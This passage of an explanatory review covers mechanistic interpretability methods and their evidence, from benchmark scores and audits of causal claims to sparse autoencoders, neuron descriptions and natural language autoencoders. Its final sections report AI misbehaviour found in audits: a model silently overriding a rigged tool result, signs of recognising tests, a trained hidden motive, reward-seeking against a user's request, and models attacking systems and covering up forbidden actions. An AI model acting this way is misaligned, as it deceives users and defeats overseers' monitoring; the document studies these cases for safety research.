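| Matching by general text similarity | 0.49–0.51 | 0.64–0.65 |
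| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (disease task only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Matching finds real examples that resemble the original text but have the new concept value, then compares the model's outputs. It doesn't use the model's internals, yet it scored better than LEACE, which erases the concept from the activations. The comparison puts LEACE at a disadvantage, because removing all linear information about a headache is not the same as writing a post by someone who doesn't have one.

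The best matching method measures similarity with a fine-tuned DeBERTa, which gave it an unusual advantage when it explained a fine-tuned DeBERTa. Its error was only 0.16 for that model, compared with 0.48 for GPT-4o. Counterfactuals written by a language model had done best on CEBaB, probably because they resembled the human edits used as the correct answers.

The texts are a possible source of error. Human annotators found the intended concept values in 94.2% of cases overall but only 84.7% for CVs. GPT-4o wrote all the texts, including those used to test explanations of GPT-4o.

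### Are proprietary models less sensitive to race and gender?

Toker and colleagues also measured how much each model's output probabilities shifted when a demographic concept changed, by summing the absolute changes. The last row gives the effect in the causal model that generated the data.

| Model | CV: race | CV: gender | CV: age | Violence: race | Violence: gender | Violence: age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
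| Qwen, fine-tuned | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.05 |
| Llama-3.1, prompted | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| True effect | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 1.27 | 1.15 |

They conclude that proprietary models are much less sensitive to demographic concepts, and suggest that developers trained them to be. The evidence is limited. The only proprietary model in the study is GPT-4o, from 2024, and Llama, whose weights are public, was less sensitive in four of the six columns. In the violence task, GPT-4o was more sensitive to race than any other model, and its sensitivity was above the true effect.

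Another, simpler explanation is that the fine-tuned models were trained on data in which the researchers had built in these effects, while Llama and GPT-4o were not. The two prompted models were also less sensitive than the fine-tuned ones to headaches and general weakness in the disease task, and there is no obvious reason to train a model to ignore those symptoms.

### What a high score establishes

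| Test | What a high score establishes | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | A feature controls one attribute without changing the others tested | That it leaves untested attributes alone |
| MIB, circuits | A circuit reproduces the model's preference between two answers | That its connections are the ones the model normally relies on |
| MIB, variables | Swapping a feature has the effect an algorithm predicts | That no other algorithm predicts the same effects |
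| AxBench, detection | A method can tell which texts contain a concept | That the model uses the concept |
| AxBench, steering | A method can add a concept while the model stays fluent and on task | That the model normally represents the concept this way, or that other concepts stay the same |
| LIBERTy | An explanation predicts how the output changes when a concept in the text changes | How the model produces that change |

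InterpBench is the only one of these tests in which researchers know the model's mechanism, because they trained the model to use a circuit they had designed. Finding that circuit is a stricter test of a method than matching the model's behaviour. But the circuit is simple, and mechanisms that arise in ordinary training may be more spread out and harder to find.

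## How well does the evidence match published claims?

When a swap changes a model's answer, the result is evidence about that swap. Papers often make stronger claims from such results, for example that a model "encodes" a concept or that some attention heads are "the" circuit for a task. Two audits from 2026 tried to measure how common such claims are.

### Two audits of interpretability papers

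Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers. They rated each claim's method and wording separately on Pearl's three levels (association, intervention and counterfactual). Probing counted as association, while activation patching and steering counted as intervention. For wording, "correlates with" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. A claim has a gap if its wording is on a higher level than its method.

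| Gap | Claims | Share | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 46.5% | The wording matches the method |
| One level | 76 | 41.1% | A patching result described as "the circuit" |
| Two levels | 23 | 12.4% | A probing result described as "encodes" |

Of the 185 scorable claims, 53.5% had a gap between the claim and its evidence (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). Gaps were as common in the rest of the papers as in the abstracts, so the short length of abstracts doesn't explain them.

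Claude Opus 4.5 made the main annotations with human oversight, and seven models then repeated the classification with a fixed prompt. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.66 for the method and 0.56 for the wording. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% across models, and Opus 4.5 found only 42% when it repeated the task. In the main annotations, Opus 4.5 was less confident about larger gaps, but agreement on confidence was 0.11, so this pattern may be specific to one model.

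The result also depends on what "encodes" means. Many researchers use it to mean "can be decoded from". Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, but their audit counted it as counterfactual. When they reclassified 12 claims whose gaps came only from conventional wording, the share with a gap fell to 47.0%. They present the audit as a measure of how readers could misunderstand papers, and warn against using it as evidence that the findings are wrong.

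The second audit, *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026), checked whether ten papers stated the assumptions that must hold for their experiments to support causal claims. For activation patching, one such assumption is that the swap doesn't open a dormant path. None of the papers had a section listing these assumptions. Six discussed them partly, and four didn't discuss them at all. Five treated a good score, such as high faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without explaining what else had to be true.

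One person coded these ten papers, which Lin and Liu chose deliberately rather than at random. Lin and Liu also report finding no section on assumptions in 30 more papers, but the two people who coded those saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract can't show whether the main text has such a section, so these papers add little to the finding.

### Three common gaps

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a very small network that illustrates two of the most common gaps between evidence and claims. The network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1.

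The first gap between evidence and claims arises when researchers treat a sufficient cause as a necessary one. Suppose components A and B both carry the input signal, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the output changes to 1, so A is sufficient. But if the input is 1 and the researcher sets A to 0, the output stays at 1 because B still carries the signal. Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend testing the effects of both adding and removing a signal. The removal test can also mislead, because the unchanged output might suggest that the network doesn't use A, even though A normally carries the signal too.

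Another mistake is to assume that a mechanism is the only one. A researcher who keeps A and sets B to zero has a circuit that gives the right output for both inputs, and so does one who keeps only B. Both circuits have perfect faithfulness and are equally small, so a preference for simple explanations can't decide between them. Further interventions can:

| Explanation | Output for 1 | Output for 0 | Output for 0, with A set to 1 | Output for 0, with B set to 1 |
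|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only B matters | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both matter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The actual network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The interventions to try are obvious here, but in a large model, much of the problem is finding ones that distinguish between explanations. Until someone finds them, we can conclude only that either path would be enough.

Researchers also generalise from the prompts they tested to all prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that rephrased prompts tend to activate different circuits. A circuit found with one sentence template may therefore explain only how the model handles that template. Wu et al. suggest that one circuit covering every phrasing may be hard to find, because people can express a task in countless ways.

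### Testing against networks with nothing to find

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a problem similar to one shown by a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found apparent responses because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. In interpretability, researchers have obtained plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks from probes, SAEs, circuit discovery and maps of which inputs matter, as well as from causal abstraction with flexible alignment maps.

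The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as an estimate. The researcher specifies which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation to consider and how to measure error. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) fits this description: the questions are swaps, the candidates are alignments, and the error is the share of wrong predictions. The researcher then repeats the whole analysis on randomised versions of the network and calculates:

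p = (1 + randomised networks that score at least as well) / (1 + all randomised networks)

If none of 100 randomised networks scores as high as the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If 30 do, p is 31/101, or about 0.31, and the trained network's score is weak evidence that it learned anything relevant.

The paper compared probes on BERT with probes on 100 randomised versions of it. For sentiment, the probes on BERT did much better than guessing at every layer, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the randomised versions at any layer. A randomised network still gives each word its own vector, so a probe can probably learn which words appear in positive reviews. BERT may still compute sentiment, since the test used only 1,000 sentences and the trained model's advantage grew in later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the randomised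 versions.

Randomising a model's layers while keeping its trained word vectors gives a baseline for measuring what the trained layers add. In a study of geography in Pythia-160M, a probe on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in places' coordinates, and adding randomised layers reduced this to 38%. The trained layers did better than the randomised ones, but much of the geographic information was already in the word vectors. A researcher who compared the probe only with guessing might have credited all of it to the layers.

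### Sparse autoencoders on random models

After a language model describes an SAE feature, researchers often score the description by testing whether a model can use it to identify other places where the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to SAEs for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and for randomised versions of the same models.

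The scores for trained and randomised models were often similar, especially for the larger models. As a control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and scores fell almost to chance. A randomised model preserves enough information about its input for an SAE to find features that respond to particular tokens, and such features are easy to describe.

Trained and randomised models did differ on another measure. In later layers, the trained models' features responded to a wider range of tokens, while the randomised models' features still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that a high average description score can't show that SAEs learn something useful from trained models, but they don't conclude that SAEs learn nothing useful.

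Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted what the SAE could learn. They fixed parts of the SAE at random values, or kept its feature directions close to random starting points. On Gemma-2-2B, these are the scores they report:

| Test | Restricted SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
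| Quality of feature descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts (RAVEL) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The restricted SAEs were still partly trained. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows up to 36% of its squared length to come from a learned direction. The similar scores show that full training barely improves results on these tests, but not that the directions don't matter.

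The experiment with artificial data is harder to dismiss because its activations were generated from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of these features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth, Top-K, recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most common features, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well and still miss rare concepts.

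Some tests do separate trained models from random ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high description scores for SAEs on a randomised GPT-2, but those features did not reappear when the researchers retrained the SAE from a different starting point. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for 175 features directly in models' coordinates. In versions of the models with randomised weights, the same search found none in Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B and 11 in Mistral 7B.

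### How certain is an interchange score?

A comparison with random networks doesn't show how precise a score is. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) notes that researchers seldom report uncertainty for circuits. For IIA, a standard formula gives a margin of error with at least 95% confidence after *n* randomly chosen swaps:

margin = √(ln(2 / 0.05) / 2n)

With 5,000 swaps, the margin is 0.019, but only if the researcher chose the number of swaps in advance. Someone who watches the score and stops when it looks good has many chances to stop at a score that is good by chance.

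Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers intervals that remain valid whenever the researcher stops. The simplest version divides the 5% risk of error among all possible stopping points. After *n* swaps, the formula uses this smaller number in place of 0.05:

0.05 × 6 / (π²n²)

This is about 3.0% for the first swap and 0.8% for the second, and the values for all *n* add up to 5%. The margin after 5,000 swaps rises to 0.046. In one of Asiaee's tests, a simplified version of an image classifier had an IIA of 0.689, so its interval is 0.643 to 0.735.

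A second method gives narrower intervals when the results vary little. To show that fewer than 10% of swaps fail, a researcher can track the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with £1 and makes bets that would be fair if exactly 10% failed. For example, each bet could multiply the money by 1.05 if a swap succeeds and by 0.55 if it fails. If the failure rate is 10% or more, the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 5%. After 62 successes in a row, the gambler has more than £20, so the researcher can stop and rule out a failure rate of 10% or more at the 5% significance level.

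Asiaee's method adjusts the size of the bets as results come in. It needed 64 swaps to confirm an IIA of at least 0.90 for a simplified classifier that scored 0.990, while the first method needed 1,141. Researchers can also look for failures deliberately without biasing the score. For example, if they test one kind of swap twice as often as planned, each of those results counts half as much.

The scores of 0.689 and 0.990 come from the same simplified classifier. The first test swapped each of its 256 neurons with 50% probability, and the second with 10% probability. A precise score therefore means little unless we know which swaps it covers. Precision also can't identify the right explanation. On the two-names task in GPT-2, five circuits of 3 to 13 heads all passed a test for recovering at least 90% of the model's normal preference. Asiaee acknowledges that the method addresses only how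 accurately researchers estimate a score. A flexible map that reaches near-perfect IIA on an untrained network would also get a narrow interval.

### Finding where an algorithm fits

Even a precise IIA can average over inputs the algorithm fits and inputs it doesn't. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li and colleagues extend the grouping method that recovered a logical formula from GPT-2 by training a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

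The experiment applied the method to Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, using prompts in which ten people each fill a container with a drink, followed by a question such as "Who filled a cup?" The proposed algorithm finds the right person's position in the list and then retrieves the name. Only 24% of input pairs passed swaps in both directions. The group that passed mostly contained questions about the first three people or the last one, while questions about the fourth to ninth fell outside it.

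IIA was 90% on new inputs selected by a rule based on position alone, and 98% on those selected by a classifier that used SAE features. Swaps between different positions should change the answer, so these scores are good evidence that Gemma uses position near the ends of the list, though position alone doesn't explain what it does in the middle.

Their result for languages in Llama-3.1-8B is less informative. A feature trained to carry the language spoken in a city had an IIA of only 14.3% overall, but about 98% for swaps between two English-speaking cities or two Spanish-speaking ones. Those swaps shouldn't change the language, so a feature with no effect would also score well on them. The scores show that swaps between languages fail, but the 98% is little evidence that the feature represents English or Spanish.

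Li and colleagues tested the method mostly on algorithms with a single variable. With several variables, small errors could add up until no large group passes.

### A checklist for reading a claim

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes a tool that uses a language model to check whether a written explanation of a circuit provides evidence for each item on a list. Such a tool can notice that a test is missing, but a reader still has to judge whether the tests were any good. Besides looking for controls such as an untrained network and new sentence templates, a reader can ask:

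1. What did the researchers change, and what did they measure? If they only trained a probe, read "encodes" as "can be decoded from".
2. Did they try removing the mechanism as well as activating it, and did they look for a second one that works equally well?
3. How wide is the margin of error, and does it allow for early stopping and for the number of candidates they tried?
4. Which inputs does the explanation fail on, and should the successful swaps have changed the answer?

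## How do they compare with neurons, sparse autoencoders and circuits?

Most of the methods described so far need an algorithm, labels or suitable pairs of texts to start from. SAEs need only activations, but they can miss rare concepts. Researchers can also start from the model instead of a hypothesis by tracing paths between features, reading neurons directly, or training a language model to describe activations in words.

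### Tracing a circuit from feature to feature

A list of the features active at each layer doesn't show how one led to another. The main obstacle is the feed-forward block, because its non-linear step makes it hard to say how much each input contributed to the output. Circuit tracing replaces the block with a transcoder, a separate network that researchers train to reproduce the block's output as a sum of sparse features:

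block output ≈ f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + … + b

Here f_i is the strength of feature *i*, d_i is the direction it adds, and *b* is a constant. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later blocks, so a signal that persists through ten layers can appear as one feature instead of ten.

The researcher then runs the model on a single prompt and freezes the attention patterns and other non-linear steps at their values for that prompt. Features now affect each other only through weighted sums. Suppose a feature with strength 2 adds the direction (1, 0.5), and a later feature's input weights are (0.8, 0.4). The earlier feature contributes 2 × (1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 2 to the later one's input. If the total input is 2.5, the earlier feature accounts for 80% of it.

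Doing this for every pair gives an attribution graph, which leads from the prompt through the features to a target, usually the logit of the next token. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) kept their graphs readable by dropping features and connections with little influence on the target.

The graph doesn't show why the attention heads attended to particular tokens, because attention patterns are held fixed. It also leaves out anything the transcoder didn't capture. Cross-layer transcoders are also not widely used. Palit and colleagues could list only a handful of applications outside Anthropic, which they attribute to the difficulty of training the transcoders at scale.

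### Finding what feeds a probe

A graph that ends at the next token may leave out something the model detected but didn't output. Palit and colleagues give the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message and continues "The platform". If the model predicts "removed", the graph explains that word, but not how the model detected the toxicity.

Their method, concept-targeted attribution, replaces the logit with a probe's score, v·h, and traces the features that raised or lowered it. They used difference-of-means directions for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. For each concept, they chose the layer where the average score of texts with the concept rose most steeply, on the grounds that the model is building the concept there rather than just carrying it forward.

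They then made two graphs for each prompt, one ending at the probe and one at the next token. They separately removed the features that appeared only in the probe's graph, only in the token's graph, and in both. The table gives the probe's score in Gemma after each removal and, in brackets, the share of prompts whose next token changed.

| Concept | Normal score | Without probe-only features | Without token-only features | Without shared features |
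|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

Palit and colleagues' results suggest that encoding a concept and generating text rely on partly separate circuits, although they conclude that the circuits are separate. Between 46% and 60% of the features in the probes' graphs were also in the tokens' graphs, and for toxicity, removing these shared features lowered the score slightly more than removing the probe-only ones. The separation was weakest for truthfulness. In Llama, the toxicity result was similar, but the truthfulness probe was only 55% accurate, and removing its features had almost no effect on its score.

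Some of the separation also follows from the design. Features found only in the token's graph are there because they matter for the token and not for the probe. Any feature after the probe's layer can change the next token but not the probe's score. The removals are still useful because they show that the graphs correctly predict which interventions affect which target.

The method may be most useful for finding out what a probe responds to. For sentiment, the most informative feature was about equally active on positive and negative film reviews, so it seems to detect the kind of text rather than the opinion. A feature in the reasoning graphs responded to choices such as "formal or casual", and appeared for 71 reasoning prompts but no factual ones. One of the main truthfulness features responded to place names, probably because many of the false statements put a city in the wrong country.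 Klein found similar problems by editing texts but had to name each nuisance first, whereas this method found the suspicious features without such a list.

Palit and colleagues also predicted each probe's accuracy from the shape of its graph, for example from how much a few features dominated it. The rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.91. However, they held out individual combinations of concept and layer, so the training data could include the same concept at the next layer. From the middle of the model onwards, graphs for neighbouring layers were about 90% the same. Predictions might be much worse for a concept missing from the training data altogether.

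### Are neurons readable after all?

SAEs and transcoders both add a trained network because researchers believed that a model's own neurons were too tangled to study. Several publications from late 2026 challenge that belief for the neurons in the middle of feed-forward blocks, where the individual axes matter to the computation.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer had almost no neurons that people could interpret. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of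 one kind of car, whereas superposition would predict that they pack unrelated things into one neuron.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The new figures are preliminary, and Cammarata warns that they depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job. For example, one neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". This history shows how the three are related, but someone who saw only the final neuron might call it polysemantic.

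In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%, so a reader can ignore most activations on most text. They grouped the remaining activations by the circuits each neuron took part in. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the others.

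AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Using only the description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a fairly easy test, since random text seldom resembles the topic the neuron responds to most. A harder test was to switch the neuron off and replace its activations with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage, which is evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses, at least when the neuron is strongly active.

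Two posts from the Anthropic Fellows Program look at what neurons write instead of what activates them. A neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation:

contribution = activation × w

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" in questions about both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but it has a single effect on the output. An automated description of when it activates missed the word "John".

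They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions, so this doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have only one meaning. The figure also depends on the Jacobian lens, the tool they used to translate output vectors into words. The lens averages the effects of small changes to an activation over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average, and that an improved version of the lens gives more reliable readings.

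If these results hold up, training an SAE or a transcoder will often be unnecessary. Researchers could trace circuits through the model's own neurons, which would avoid reconstruction error and features that change with the random starting point. Methods that look for variables in the residual stream would be less affected, because its coordinates still have no special status. A variable can also be spread over several readable neurons, as in the calendar experiment, where Llama spread the sum over 28. Shone and Dunlap similarly found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly represent related concepts.

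In the post *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons chosen without any labelled examples usually detected harmful text better than keyword search, but less well than trained classifiers. They steered the model about as well as trained methods did. A researcher with good labels therefore still has a reason to train a probe for detection, but less reason to train a steering vector.

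*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, accepts much of the work but points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories can check it on those laboratories' unpublished architectures. It also notes that this research was originally meant, in part, to explain unexpected behaviour and anticipate problems. The choice of test prompts therefore matters. For instance, a 2.9% rise in average loss could hide a much larger effect on a few unusual prompts, where weak activations might matter most.

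### Turning activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer, V, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor, R, reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises the average error:

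loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. In the finished versions, the descriptions were enough to recover 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

This loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, just as an SAE's loss doesn't require its features to match concepts, so the two copies could have developed a private code. To discourage this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the preceding text, and penalised the verbalizer for straying too far from its starting point. They then tested for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to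 be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also checked the descriptions against the input and found that many specific claims were false. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a source the text never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more reliable, as were claims that recurred at several nearby tokens. Removing true claims from a description hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for testing individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the descriptions became more informative.

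Descriptions can also be checked by intervention. In one test, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description at the end of that line suggested that the model was planning to rhyme it with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two results. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the edit worked only about half the time and some lines were garbled.

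This could have worked just by promoting words about mice. In another experiment that avoids this problem, a system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model gave even numbers although the user asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, even though the edit named no number. However, the behaviour itself was fragile and seems not to reproduce on Anthropic's public service.

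### What the descriptions added to an audit

Anthropic used the method while checking Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language long before the model wrote any of it, and suggested that the model represented the user as a non-native English speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. They would probably not have found these examples by testing for a particular label or algorithm, because nobody had thought to ask how the model represented the user's first language.

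In another case, the model had to use a tool to solve a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question, and they outweighed the tool's result.

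The audit also looked for signs that the model recognised when it was being tested, because a model that does so may behave differently in real use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can observe what the model actually represents, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. It generally fell when they made prompts more realistic, and rose when they steered the model towards treating the situation as a test. They counted a transcript as showing signs of recognition if any of 50 sampled descriptions mentioned a test, so the percentages are better for comparing conditions than for estimating how often the model suspects it is being tested.

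In a separate exercise, an AI agent had to discover the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with natural language autoencoders and in less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the misbehaving model, so it may have drawn on information about the motive in its own weights as well as in the activation. This matters little to an auditor who only wants a lead, but it complicates claims about what the activation contains. Flexible alignment maps pose a similar problem, because they can perform computations that researchers then attribute to the model.

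### What each approach requires and offers

| Approach | What the researcher supplies | What it can reveal unasked | What an intervention can test | Cost and scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | An algorithm and pairs of inputs | Nothing outside the algorithm | Whether a swap gives the answer the algorithm predicts | A new search for each variable and location |
| Probe or difference of means | Labelled texts | Nothing outside the labels | Whether adding or removing the direction changes the output | Cheap enough to run on every token |
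| Sparse shift autoencoder | Pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts | The concepts that vary within pairs | Whether each concept can be steered | Light training, but suitable pairs are hard to find |
| SAE | A large collection of activations | Features common enough to learn | Whether a feature affects the output | Heavy training, then cheap to run |
| Circuit tracing | A prompt, a target and a trained transcoder | The features that lead to the target | Whether removing them changes it | Very heavy training and a new graph for each prompt |
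| Neurons | Descriptions, which AI agents can write | The roles of individual neurons | Whether switching a neuron off changes the output | No extra training, but a great many neurons to describe |
| Natural language autoencoder | A large collection of activations | Themes nobody thought to look for | Whether editing a description changes the output | Two language models to train and about 500 tokens of text per activation |

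Reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B's natural language autoencoder took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A probe can monitor every token, but only for a concept someone has already chosen. The wrong-sum case suggests using an open-ended method to propose an explanation and a more precise one to test it. DAS could test the explanation if it is specific enough to write as an algorithm.

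### Useful tools or complete explanations?

The acceptable trade-offs depend on the purpose of the research. Many researchers hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely, an aim that Barez and colleagues call ambitious interpretability. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from this aim. Under what they call pragmatic interpretability, researchers choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and that they are well placed to solve, then measure their progress by experiment. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes measuring this progress with proxy tasks, which researchers can test on today's models. By this standard, a crude probe that catches misbehaviour is better than an elegant circuit with no practical use.

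Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a task carries over to new situations only if the evidence rules out other explanations for it. The probe in the price-range experiment, for example, predicted correct answers well until the currency changed. Testing other currencies would have exposed this weakness without any theory of the mechanism, which supports the pragmatic approach. But researchers can test only the changes they think of. When a monitor has to work on behaviour nobody has seen yet, researchers need some reason to expect that it tracks the right variable, and a good score on a proxy task doesn't provide one.

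Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus mainly on breaking models into interpretable components and working out how these interact. Over the past year, it has shifted towards work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

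One reason is that a model's written reasoning may be becoming a poorer guide to what it does. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that read activations could help detect what the written reasoning leaves out.

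The other main reason is that models have already misbehaved, including by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey explains that investigations of these incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted and which parts of the context drove its decision. A probe or a written description may suggest what the model was "thinking". To establish what drove the decision, investigators will still need to change the suspected factor and see whether the model acts differently.
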